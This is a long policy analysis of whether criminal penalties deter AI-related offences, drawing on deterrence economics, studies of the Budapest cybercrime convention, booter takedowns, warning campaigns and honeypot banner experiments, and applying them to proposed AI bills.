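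*Getting Deterrence Right* (Mears and Stafford, 2025) argues that the whole literature has framed its question badly. Researchers usually study the certainty of punishment on its own, although every punishment also varies in severity and speed, and the three interact. The paper concludes that it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters. Becker's formula supports the point about interaction. Adding ten years to a sentence that reaches one offender in 1,000 raises the expected loss by less than four days, while adding ten years to one that reaches half of all offenders raises it by five years. The evidence that long sentences deter poorly comes mainly from crimes whose perpetrators often escape, so it is less relevant to a few companies under permanent inspection, where severity could matter more.

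### What deters companies

Companies might be expected to weigh the risk of punishment more carefully than burglars do. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched for every study of how laws, penalties and inspections affect corporate offences, mostly pollution and financial crimes such as price-fixing. They found 265 that qualified and pooled the results by type of measure. In the pooled results, a positive number means less crime, and a number near zero means no visible effect.

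Across five studies that compared companies, law alone had an average effect of 0.021, just short of statistical significance. Two studies that followed regions over time found a slight effect in the opposite direction. Punitive sanctions such as fines and prosecutions had no consistent effect. Combinations of different measures gave the clearest results, with correlations of 0.114 for companies and 0.096 for individuals. Both are statistically significant but small. A correlation of 0.114 accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the variation in offending.

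"Combinations" covered any mixture of measures, so 0.114 is not the effect of adding inspections to a criminal law. The underlying studies also compared companies at a single point in time, and the companies may have differed in other ways. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare methods, they found weaker effects in the more rigorous studies, and they call the overall evidence inconclusive.

Schell-Busey's *What Works?* (2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly deterred companies when used alone, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures again worked more consistently. According to the policy essay *In Search of Donald Campbell*, inspections seem particularly important because they make detection more likely. These findings modestly support Husak's view that criminal law and milder measures work best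 together, and they suggest that most of the benefit of a superintelligence ban would come from its new department.

### The model applied to four kinds of offender

A 15-year-old who uses a chatbot to break into a company's computers does it for amusement and standing among friends, and probably has no idea what the maximum sentence is. Two of Nagin's preferred studies tested deterrence at the age of majority, when offenders move to adult courts with much harsher penalties. In Florida, crime fell at 18 by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. In a national survey, young men who reached the age of majority put their chance of jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher, but the researcher found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. A longer sentence for AI-assisted hacking would be unlikely to deter this teenager any better.

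A professional fraudster abroad does calculate. Suppose he makes $200,000 a year more from crime than from honest work, values a year of freedom at the same amount, and runs a one in 1,000 risk each year of a 20-year sentence. His expected penalty is $4,000 a year. Doubling the sentence raises it to $8,000, still only 4 per cent of his gain. Raising the risk to 5 per cent, with the original sentence, would wipe out the gain. Tyler notes that deterrence does work on crimes people commit for money, such as burglary, so a threat could deter him. But police can seldom arrest him while he stays in a country that will not extradite him.

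An engineer at a frontier developer is much easier to deter, and a short prison sentence is enough. Suppose she earns $1 million a year on an unlawful project and could earn $900,000 on a lawful one. She gains $100,000 a year by breaking the law, but a 5 per cent chance of three years in prison would cost her $150,000 in expected pay. She would also lose her reputation, and Nagin observes that such informal consequences may far exceed the formal penalty and can begin with the arrest.

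But the threat of prison can deter an engineer only if she believes that the project is illegal. If the offence is vague enough for her to doubt this, she will think the risk of prison is near zero, and a longer maximum sentence will not change her mind. An engineer who believes that the system will cure cancer also has much more to gain from the project than her salary.

The company has far more to gain. Suppose it is worth $500 billion and expects an illegal system to add $100 billion. A $1 billion fine would not deter it even if conviction were certain. It could pay the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day for more than 13 years before losing the gain. Dissolution would be a stronger deterrent. If breaking the ban would leave the company worth $600 billion if it escaped dissolution and nothing if it didn't, its expected value would rise only if the chance of dissolution were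 below one in six.

That calculation assumes that dissolution would destroy all the company's value, but shareholders would probably recover something from the sale of its assets. It also assumes that prosecutors would carry out the threat. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002 over documents about its client Enron, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A company that knows this history may doubt that any government would close a business that millions of customers depend on.

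### Harms too large for punishment

In all four examples, the offender has enough to lose and a court can take it away. Either condition may fail in a catastrophe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $100 million because it cannot lose more than its assets. A $200 million safety measure that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm to others by $5 billion but the company's expected liability by only $50 million, so a company that considered only its liability would not pay for it.

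One remedy is to require minimum assets or liability insurance before anyone may start a risky activity. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that either requirement may improve decisions about whether to take a risk and how much care to use, but may also shut out small firms that would have done more good than harm. Insurance strengthens the incentive to take care when the insurer can observe how careful the client is, and weakens it when the insurer cannot. Insurers would find it hard to judge how careful an AI laboratory is, and few would cover a trillion dollars.

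Prison partly solves this problem, since a bankrupt person can still lose years of freedom. But it fails for the worst disasters, after which there may be no courts left. Suppose a director believes that a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If that happens he dies too, so the threat of later punishment gives him no further reason to avoid it. He already counts the risk to himself but may ignore the risk to everyone else. The law ordinarily corrects such neglect by punishing people after the harm. Here the threat has to apply to an earlier step, and he has to expect that somebody will notice that step before the disaster. Deterrence then depends almost entirely on inspection.

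Rivals limit what deterrence can achieve even when it works. Tyler describes how, when a drug dealer goes to prison, another soon takes over, which is why, on one estimate, locking offenders up lowers the crime rate by only about 6 per cent. Few organisations could replace a leading AI laboratory, but any that could would have strong reason to try. If a law stops three laboratories out of four, the fourth has less competition for the same prize, so the gain in Becker's formula rises.

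A national ban removes one reason to race, because a company that would rather stop but fears losing to a domestic competitor can stop if the same law binds both. That assurance may matter more to cautious companies than the penalty does to reckless ones. It does not extend to competitors abroad, so the law would at best delay the banned systems, which is useful if other people use the time to make them safer.

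### Prison for executives

Supporters of prison sentences have a good answer to some of these objections. A company can pass the cost of a fine on to shareholders or customers, but a chief executive cannot pass on a prison term. Becker's model supports their argument, because people who earn more lose more income in prison. A billionaire would hardly notice a $10 million fine but would lose as many years to a prison term as anyone else.

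Simpson and colleagues suggest that managers may respond to the threat of punishment where companies don't, because managers often know the regulators personally, care about their good opinion, and may lose their jobs over a breach. But in their analysis of financial crime, penalties against companies were correlated with less crime, and penalties against individuals with more. They treat this only as a hint that punishing the company works better, and the other set of studies of individuals showed no significant effect.

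That evidence does not justify dropping prison for executives, but the executive argument supports prison in general, not sentences as long as 20 years. A six-month sentence already brings most of what a director fears, including arrest, disgrace and the first night in a cell. If Nagin's curve applies to directors, a modest term that they think likely would deter them more than a 20-year term that they think impossible.

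### Concealment and chilled research

The threat of a severe penalty can encourage people to hide a breach it failed to prevent. Suppose a manager discovers that her company has trained a model with a forbidden trait. Reporting it would give prosecutors their evidence, and she estimates that she would then face a 10 per cent chance of a 20-year sentence, an expected loss of two years. If she keeps quiet, she estimates the chance at 1 per cent, an expected loss of about ten weeks. A further five years for lying to investigators would raise the expected loss from silence only to three months, so reporting would still be riskier for her.

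A legislature can change these figures by protecting people who report promptly and by making discovery more likely. Tyler notes that people hide their behaviour to avoid punishment, and that some kinds are harder to hide. People who work for cash can conceal far more income than employees whose employers withhold their tax. Computing companies could similarly make AI development harder to hide by reporting large training runs directly to the regulator. These reports would show the size of a run but not what the model had learned to do, so the regulator would still need people inside the laboratory to report that.

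Equal penalties for lesser and worse crimes can also weaken deterrence, because someone who has committed the lesser crime has less reason to stop there. Economists call the principle that worse crimes should carry worse punishments marginal deterrence. Crino, Immordino and Piccolo found in *Marginal Deterrence at Work* that American states with higher maximum penalties also impose longer sentences, as one would expect if states were trying to keep punishments graduated. The Sanders bill sets the same 20-year maximum for breaching the temporary pause and for building superintelligence. Judges could still punish the two differently, but a company already in breach of the pause would have no guarantee of a lighter punishment if it stopped.

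Computer crime law offers some evidence that this can go wrong. Hui, Kim and Wang (2013), in *Marginal deterrence in the enforcement of law*, studied attacks that overwhelm websites with traffic and found them 43 to 52 per cent more intense once countries enforced the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. They attributed this to a failure of marginal deterrence. The result is shaky, because the same researchers later found that the treaty reduced such attacks. They also argued that a higher standard of proof would restore some marginal deterrence but increase the number of offences.

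Broad hacking laws have harmed security research more directly. In August 2008 the Boston transport authority used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims as well as prosecutions, to sue three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had found flaws in its ticket system. A judge forbade them to present the work at a conference, and another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. In May 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The instruction binds only prosecutors, so companies can still sue. It shows that officials took the danger to research seriously, though nobody knows how many researchers had kept quiet by then.

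Researchers who test AI systems would have a similar problem under the superintelligence bill, because it covers possession. If a tester got a downloaded model to break into a computer, a report warning others would also be evidence against the tester. A clearly defined exemption in the statute for good-faith testing would fix this with little downside. A promise of restraint from prosecutors would protect testers less, because a later administration could withdraw it.

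## Cross-country studies of cybercrime laws

If the chance of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence, a new offence should reduce crime most where police can reach the offenders. Cybercrime law is a good test of this, because countries have outlawed similar conduct in different years and with very different means of enforcement. By the end of 2021, 156 countries had a cybercrime law, according to *Banking system stability* (Cumming, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

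### What the Budapest Convention requires

Most of the research concerns the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, which about 80 states have joined. Members must make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission, intercept private data, damage data or seriously hinder a system, for example by flooding a website or server with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). The treaty also covers computer fraud and forgery. All these offences require intent, so the treaty does not require members to punish a company whose AI agent breaks into a computer unprompted.

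Of the offences in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, Article 6 comes closest to covering AI tools. It covers making, selling or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, but only if the person intends it for use in a crime, and it exempts authorised testing. Countries may opt out of most of the article. Argentina opted out of the part on possession because its criminal law does not punish preparatory acts of this kind, according to the list of reservations published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property.

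The rest of the treaty is about evidence and cooperation. If a hacker uses infected computers in Romania to attack a bank in Norway, the evidence is in the logs of Romanian internet providers, which may delete them within weeks. Norwegian police can ask a Romanian contact point, which must be available day and night, to have the logs preserved at once, and formally request their contents later. Police can use the treaty's investigative powers for any crime with electronic evidence, according to a paper published by the US National Academies.

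Such help often depends on dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries. In 2000 prosecutors in the Philippines dropped their case against the man suspected of writing the ILOVEYOU worm, which had infected millions of computers worldwide, because no Philippine law forbade what he was accused of doing. An offence that police rarely use at home can therefore still be useful, because it lets them help a foreign investigation.

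### Attacks before and after the treaty

Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, tested whether the treaty reduced denial-of-service attacks. They studied 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The treaty was in force in 23 of those countries for at least part of that period.

The attack data came from the *Backscatter Dataset*, which CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego, published for about one week in each quarter. Many attackers put random, forged return addresses on the traffic they send. The victim's computer replies to those addresses, and some of the replies reach a large block of unused addresses. Researchers who monitor the block can identify the victim and estimate how many attacks are under way. Moore, Voelker and Savage introduced this method in *Inferring Internet Denial-of-Service Activity*. Police statistics would not have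 helped, because recorded cybercrime rises when police get better at recording it.

Hui and colleagues measured how attacks on each country changed once it enforced the treaty, relative to the change in other countries on the same days. Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because rich countries with many computers attract attacks whatever their laws. If attacks fell by 20 per cent in countries that had just begun enforcing the treaty and by 5 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a reduction of roughly 15 per cent. The study also allowed for a separate trend in each country and controlled for national cybercrime laws, income, unemployment, internet use and the quality of government.

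The study found that enforcement reduced attacks by at least 11.8 per cent. The table shows how the estimate changes with the comparison. The percentages are converted from the logarithmic coefficients in the study's appendices.

| Comparison | Attacks on enforcing countries |
|---|---|
| Only the 23 enforcing countries, early against late adopters | 16% fewer |
| Only the 41 Council of Europe members | 13% fewer |
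| Countries that began enforcing in 2006, against countries that never did | 44% fewer |
| All countries, 2004 | 28% more |
| All countries, 2005 | No significant change |
| All countries, 2006 | 23% fewer |
| All countries, 2007 | 22% fewer |
| All countries, 2008 | 34% fewer |
| First year of enforcement | 19% fewer |
| Second year | 24% fewer |
| Third year | 38% fewer |
| Fourth year | 67% fewer |

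Countries that choose to join the treaty may be improving their security anyway, so the most convincing comparison is among the 23 enforcing countries, which all joined eventually but at different times. The largest figures are weaker evidence. At most a few of the 78 countries in the 2006 comparison had enforced the treaty, since 83 of the full 106 never did. The fourth-year figure can only come from countries that enforced it by the end of 2005, mostly small states in eastern Europe.

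The rise in 2004 is hard to explain. The treaty came into force that July, and attackers may have needed time to notice it, but a delay would explain a lack of change, not an increase.

In their 2013 paper, Hui and colleagues had instead found that attacks became more intense after enforcement, with no significant fall in a country's chance of being attacked. That paper covered 240 countries and measured attacks differently, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But the estimate changed sign between two papers by the same team on the same treaty, so it deserves less confidence than the precision of "11.8 per cent" suggests.

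### Why the opt-outs matter

Twelve of the 23 countries joined with reservations, which are formal statements that a country will not apply some part of the treaty. Attacks did not decline in those countries, according to a summary from HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui works. Attacks fell by up to 68.7 per cent in countries that enforced the treaty in full. The reservation about preserving stored data for foreign police was associated with more attacks.

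All 23 countries had agreed to punish the same attacks. If outlawing these attacks were enough to deter them, the terms on which a country helped foreign police should have made little difference. By Hassemer's test, which is based on the means available for applying a law, the offence would be closer to symbolic in countries that opted out.

But the treaty lets countries refuse to preserve data on grounds of dual criminality only for crimes outside its own list of offences. The German, Austrian and Andorran reservations, for instance, do not apply to offences under Articles 2 to 11, and denial-of-service attacks come under Article 5. These three countries joined after 2008, but the limit applies to every member. So on paper, a country with this reservation still had to preserve evidence of the attacks that Hui and colleagues counted.

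The reservation may only have been a sign that a government was reluctant to cooperate in general. The result could also be due to chance, since the study compares only 12 countries with 11. Or attackers may have had a vague idea of which countries were safe without knowing the legal details. The study's appendix reproduces posts from a hacker forum, most of them written after the period studied, to show that attackers think about borders. One user recommended routing attacks through a country that would not cooperate with the victim's police. Another reassured a beginner, "It's impossible for the police to do anything about it so far overseas." A third thought China punished hacking with death. Users this poorly informed are unlikely to have read the reservations to a treaty. The result is therefore better evidence that cooperation matters than that any particular clause does.

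Countries with more domestic cybercrime laws had fewer attacks in most of the regressions, though the link in the 2006 comparison was too weak to distinguish from chance. The study therefore does not show that national offences are useless.

### Displacement to other countries

A fall in attacks on one country is less valuable if the attackers move elsewhere. Hui and colleagues measured what share of each country's network connections led to countries that enforced the treaty. A larger share went with more attacks on countries outside the treaty and fewer on countries inside it. They concluded that attackers had moved to comparable but less protected targets. According to HKUST, they thought the worldwide effect of piecemeal enforcement would be "ambiguous at best".

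Connections to countries with ordinary domestic cybercrime laws showed the reverse pattern, and deterrence theory offers no obvious reason why they should.

Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, studied where attacks came from, using reports from 62 countries between 2003 and 2007. They estimated that signing the Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks from a country by 15.81 to 24.77 per cent. This does not confirm that criminal laws reduce attacks, because a signature creates no offence. They found no significant effect of ratification, the step that binds a country, and attributed this to the small number of countries that had ratified.

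The signature estimate also rests on few countries. Most signatories had signed by the end of 2002, before the data begin, and only nine signed during the period studied. The study also measured each country's share of all attacks, so if hackers moved attacks from a signatory to a non-signatory, the signatory's share would fall even though the total stayed the same.

Wang and Kim's other results suggest that this happened. When only one of two countries had signed, attacks from the two were less likely to rise and fall together. They also cite an earlier study by Png and colleagues, who found no significant deterrent effect when countries enforced their own laws, but a substantial rise in attacks from other countries when the United States enforced its laws.

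Kim, Wang and Ullrich (2012), in *A Comparative Study of Cyberattacks*, called the movement of attackers between countries "risk arbitrage", by analogy with traders who exploit price differences between markets. They calculated how many attacks to expect from each of 75 countries, given its economy, population and internet use. In 2009, six countries with few attacks in total still produced far more than expected, and none of the six had signed the treaty. But Germany and the United States remained among the leading sources after ratifying. When attacks from the United States fell, attacks from Romania tended to rise, more so than from any other country, although Romania was already a member. Treaty membership therefore does not fully explain where attackers went.

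A country's attack figures may be a poor guide to where the hackers live. *What Drives Cybercrime* describes how someone in one country can use infected computers in another to attack a website in a third. Police need help from all three, and one unwilling government may stop the investigation.

### What the attack data leave out

The backscatter method detects only denial-of-service attacks that use forged addresses. If attackers switched to networks of hijacked computers that used their own addresses, the attacks would disappear from the data but still take websites offline. That would look like deterrence if the switch happened sooner in countries that had joined the treaty. The data also could not show whether hackers had moved from denial-of-service attacks to fraud or data theft.

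SecurityBrief Asia reports that the security company NETSCOUT counted more than eight million denial-of-service attacks in the second half of 2025, and that customers with little skill can now hire someone else's attack network. People who pay for attacks may never think about treaties, and police have increasingly gone after the sellers.

### Later studies of cybercrime laws

The broadest recent evidence concerns banks. Cumming and colleagues compared 20,050 banks in 132 countries between 1990 and 2021. Their main measure was how far a bank's profits would have to fall, in multiples of their usual variation, to use up its capital. After a country enacted a cybercrime law, this margin grew by 2.5 per cent in their basic comparison, and by 13.5 per cent when they compared each country only with countries that had not yet passed a law. (They report the first figure as 0.69 per cent because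 they divide the coefficient by the average of a logarithm.) Using a University of Maryland database, they also found fewer recorded incidents and smaller losses after enactment. That database begins in 2014, so it allows before-and-after comparisons only for countries that passed their laws after it began.

Cumming and colleagues found that the laws had a stronger effect on banks in countries with more extradition treaties and a stronger rule of law, which agrees with the evidence from the Budapest Convention. The effect was also stronger where the maximum prison term was longer. This is some evidence that severity deters, though most deterrence studies find its effect weak, and countries with long sentences may differ from others in many ways. In countries with legal systems derived from German civil law, the laws seemed to make banks less stable.

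The cybercrime laws had less effect where banking rules were already strict, as one would expect if regulators had prevented much of the harm. They had more effect where companies faced heavier penalties for mishandling customers' data. Many cybercrime statutes also impose security duties on companies, so a study of when countries enacted them cannot show whether the criminal offences or the security duties protected the banks.

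The dates of the laws are uncertain. The data put Costa Rica's cybercrime law in 1970, the year of the country's general penal code. An error there hardly affects the result, because the sample starts in 1990, but similar errors for other countries would affect it.

In 2009 one country outlawed programs for breaking into computers. To measure the effect on lawful discussion of security, Wang, Geng and Kim compared two of the country's technical forums with an English-language forum that the law did not cover, using more than 250,000 threads by over 50,000 users. NUS Computing's *The Chilling Effect of Anti-Hacking Laws* (2026) reports that this discussion fell 27 to 34 per cent more steeply on the affected forums. When the researchers modelled individual behaviour, the effect was only one to two per cent among people who had previously written about security. These experienced contributors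 mostly kept posting about it, but newcomers stopped.

### Which AI offences resemble these cases

AI-assisted fraud and hacking are the closest match to the crimes in these studies. The offenders act on purpose, choose their victims and can work from another country, and the Budapest Convention already covers most of what they do. A special offence of AI-assisted hacking would therefore add little to the help foreign police can already give. The AI Fraud Accountability Act's provision for working with foreign police is closer to what appears to have reduced denial-of-service attacks.

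Offences involving AI tools resemble those in Article 6, but a general AI model that can find security flaws is seldom designed "primarily" for crime, and defenders use the same ability to repair software. The superintelligence bill would forbid possession of a system that can hack, and its published descriptions do not mention a requirement of criminal purpose. The forum study suggests that students and other beginners would be the first to stop experimenting under such a law.

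The attack studies offer almost no guidance on companies whose AI agents misbehave without being told to. They concern people who deliberately break the law and try not to leave a trace, whereas these companies' names and addresses are public.

Bans on building superintelligence differ most from cybercrime laws. Researchers could not count victims before and after such a ban, and an average reduction of 12 or even 40 per cent would offer little protection if one remaining project could cause the disaster. Displacement would probably be slower, because a hacker can change targets in minutes while a laboratory would need years to move its chips, electricity supply and staff. Dual criminality would still be an obstacle. If only the United States had a ban, most members of the Budapest Convention would have to preserve a laboratory's training records at the request of American investigators,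 but they could refuse to hand them over. Members with a reservation like Germany's could refuse even to preserve them, and countries outside the treaty, such as China, would have no duty to do either. An international ban would therefore need a shared offence and a duty to preserve evidence quickly, including computing logs and model weights.

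## Measured effects of police operations and warnings

The cross-country studies cannot easily separate the effects of a cybercrime law from those of other changes that occur when a country adopts it. The effects of police operations are easier to isolate because the operations happen on known dates and the law stays the same before and after. The best-measured operations targeted booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks.

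### Attacks for hire

Booter customers open an account, pay $10 to $20 for a month and enter the address of the computer they want to attack. An attack usually lasts five to ten minutes, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). It can cut off a home connection or an unprotected website, but seldom a large website. Many customers are young video-game players who want to knock an opponent offline, and some teenagers have used booters to disrupt online school exams.

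Running a booter or buying an attack from one is a crime in most countries, although operators often claim to sell a tool for customers to test their own servers. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) report in *Booting the Booters* that operators who took part in research in 2014 were not worried about the police. Many customers wrongly believed that using a booter was legal. The offence therefore had little deterrent effect before police began to enforce it, and any later fall in attacks must have come from enforcement, publicity or chance.

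### Trials and takedowns, 2016 to 2019

Booters commonly use a technique called reflection. The attacker sends a small request to a badly configured server and forges the return address, so the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoy servers that look suitable for reflection. The decoys record each request and the victim's address but do not send the flood.

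Collier and colleagues used five years of these records and modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019. Their regression forecast each week's attacks from steady growth of about 1 per cent a week, the month and the date of Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. Where the count stayed well below the forecast for several weeks, they added a term for the drop. The term for December 2018 is −0.393, which means attacks were about 32.5 per cent below the forecast (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.675).

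Five dips were statistically significant, and each began around the time of a police operation, a court case or the closure of a market. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each dip by its length. For example, a fall of 30 per cent for 13 weeks is equivalent to 3.9 weeks without attacks.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Length | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
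| Forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Even the largest figure in that column is only about 7 per cent of a year's attacks.

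The forum was HackForums, a large English-language site where booters advertised and customers compared them. Its owner closed the booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent, so the longest dip followed a private decision rather than a seizure or a conviction. The cause of the dip is still uncertain, because a huge attack a week earlier had made Twitter and Netflix unavailable to many people, and the publicity alone may have frightened sellers and customers.

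In December 2018 the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 domain names. Seven booters went offline at once, including two of the three largest. The remaining large booter then gained about 60 per cent of the market, and growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. The dip that began in late October 2018 ended in about the week of the FBI operation, so the model may have split one long decline between two causes.

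Taking down a single site had less effect. Police seized the domain of Webstresser, then the biggest booter, and arrested its alleged administrators, but the market recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent, which Collier and colleagues attribute to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Publicised sentences had no consistent effect. The study's timeline lists six sentencings in the modelled period, and only two coincide with a significant dip. Neither of those two sentences sent anyone to prison. The vDOS defendant received a suspended term, and the Mirai defendant received six months of home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. No significant dip followed when a British court sentenced another operator, aged 19, to 24 months in custody in April 2017. Six cases are too few to compare the effects of harsher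 and lighter sentences, but they fit the general finding that longer sentences add little deterrence.

The method is biased towards finding that enforcement works, because Collier and colleagues looked for dips in attacks and then for events that might explain them. With a dozen events in less than three years, some would fall near a dip by chance. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that unknown factors may have caused the drops. The best evidence of a real effect is that the dips varied between countries in ways that make sense. For instance, attacks on France hardly changed after the FBI operation, possibly because French speakers had their own booters.

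Some of the decline may also reflect a switch from one attack method to another. From March 2019 the attack totals that booters published on their own websites kept growing, while the counts from the decoy servers levelled off. The researchers think that booters were switching from reflection to networks of hijacked computers, whose attacks the decoys cannot detect.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

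In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and US authorities charged six people. The FBI seized 13 more domains in May 2023. Vu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, helped police choose the targets and hosted the page that replaced the seized sites, which let them collect more than 20 million records of visits. They combined these logs with four sets of attack data, 1,704 forum posts and over 34,000 messages from booters' Telegram channels.

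Twenty-five of the 48 booters seized in December returned, half of them within 19 hours and most by changing only the ending of their web address. The returning sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, but attacks recovered. Two big booters that accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks survived both operations, and small new ones replaced those that closed. Seizures hurt the sellers they targeted but did much less to reduce demand.

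Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent for six weeks at most. Their regression terms, converted to percentages, vary more widely. They also estimated the change around Christmas 2021, when police seized nothing.

| Source of the attack counts | December 2022, with seizures | Christmas 2021, without seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoy servers | 39% fewer | 37% fewer |
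| AmpPot, another network of decoys | 43% fewer | 24% more (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type booters mostly use | 16% fewer | 18% fewer |
| NETSCOUT, other attacks | No significant change | 20% fewer |
| Booters' own published totals | 13% fewer | 9% fewer (not significant) |

Three of the five rows show a similar fall in a winter without seizures, even though the model already adjusts for the time of year. Vu and colleagues accept that the takedown's effect may be smaller than the measured drop. They argue that the effect was real because all four sources showed a significant fall in 2022, compared with only two in 2021, and because NETSCOUT's count of booter-type attacks reached its lowest level after the seizures. This evidence reasonably supports some effect, but not a 40 per cent effect.

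The May 2023 operation had no clear effect on attacks. Nine of its 11 targets were booters that had come back after the December seizures, and all 11 came back after the May operation, half of them within 42 hours. Operators had also begun to move their domains out of reach of American authorities. American companies had registered 88 per cent of the domains seized in December but only 69 per cent of those seized in May.

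Both operations mostly spared the customers, although police could have traced many of them. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a service that hides the visitor's IP address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Police tend to leave customers alone because they believe most are minors. The lack of enforcement is therefore partly deliberate, and raising customers' risk of detection would take few resources.

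Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters, waited for people to register, and then showed them a warning. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, and most visitors had gone after a week. The agency revealed the operation in March 2023 so that customers would wonder whether the next booter was also run by the police. Forum users later wrote more often about being arrested than they had five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. There were few such posts, and the researchers cannot tell which of several police tactics changed people's minds.

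*Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on the team's findings, concludes that police should keep applying pressure, especially around Christmas and school holidays, and should not expect a final victory. The failure of the May operation shows that repetition alone may not be enough, since the operators who remain after one seizure are the most committed and best prepared.

### Warnings to people who search for attacks

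From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google advertisements telling young people in the UK who searched for terms connected with booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, using an index that starts at 100 in June 2016. In 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign the US slope rose to 6.8, while the UK slope fell to −0.1. Growth in the UK resumed only after August.

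This would be a large return on adverts that cost a few thousand pounds, but it is one comparison between two countries. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, point out that NCA officers were also visiting suspected users at home and holding workshops for them. They suggest that the visits, alone or combined with the adverts, may explain the result. The campaign also began within days of the vDOS sentencing in Britain. In January 2018 the adverts appeared about 12,700 times and attracted 517 clicks, so they could have had a large effect only if a few hundred people were responsible for many attacks or if seeing an advert was enough to deter people.

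Moneva and Leukfeldt tested the idea on seven later advertising campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They used about two million attacks recorded by the same Cambridge decoys, and compared the change in attacks on each country with the change in similar countries that ran no adverts, such as Belgium and Germany. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 per cent during one of the two Dutch campaigns. Even if no campaign had any effect, seven tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

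Each test used only three or four comparison countries, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect. Even the estimated 27 per cent fall in Denmark was not statistically significant. Attackers can also live in a different country from their victims. In the records of one booter, 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so Dutch adverts could have reached at most about half of those attackers. The results are compatible with a small benefit but do not confirm that adverts can stop the growth of attacks in a whole country.

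Collier and colleagues think that new customers join because they have heard that booting is harmless and practically legal, and that the British adverts contradicted this. If the adverts did work, they probably changed people's view of booting rather than their estimate of the risk. That expressive effect would have come from publicity for an old offence, so a legislature should not expect it from passing a new offence without telling potential offenders.

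### Warning banners on decoy computers

Criminologists have also tested warnings in randomised experiments, which largely rule out coincidence. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) connected decoy computers to an American university's network and let intruders break in by guessing passwords. They randomised whether an intruder then saw a banner warning that unauthorised access was illegal. One experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and another recorded 3,768 on 502 computers.

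The warning banner shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. Maimon and colleagues call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders carry on but limit what they do to reduce their risk.

Later experiments gave the idea less support. In *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) used 295 decoys at a Chinese university to test a moral appeal, a legal threat and a vague threat. They expected intruders who felt threatened to check sooner whether anyone else was on the system. Of 36 comparisons between a warning and no warning, one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. An earlier analysis of the same intrusions had found that the moral appeal reduced the number of commands intruders typed, while both threats increased it. Howell and colleagues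 add that some intruders may not have been able to read the warnings.

Sobesto (2015), one of Maimon's co-authors, examined what intruders did next, such as using the decoy to attack other computers, and concluded that deterrence did not appear to work (*Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior*). In another of Maimon's experiments, the banner had no significant overall effect on whether intruders browsed the files or changed who could open them, according to a Crime and Justice Research Alliance profile of the criminologist (*David Maimon*).

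A simpler explanation for the shorter visits is that a long message can confuse automated scripts, regardless of its content. Most visits came from such scripts, which search the reply for a few expected characters. When researchers repeated the original experiment for a year on the same university network, they gave a third group of computers meaningless filler text of the same length as the warning. Neither the warning nor the filler shortened the intrusions. In a separate year-long test, intruders had to solve a puzzle that programs usually fail, and the number of humans was far smaller than earlier studies had assumed.

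Random assignment gave reliable evidence, but only on whether a warning banner changes what happens after a break-in. The banners did not raise anyone's real chance of arrest, and people saw them only after committing the offence. The booter studies measure how real arrests and seizures affect the number of crimes, but police did not assign the operations at random, so the evidence is less reliable.

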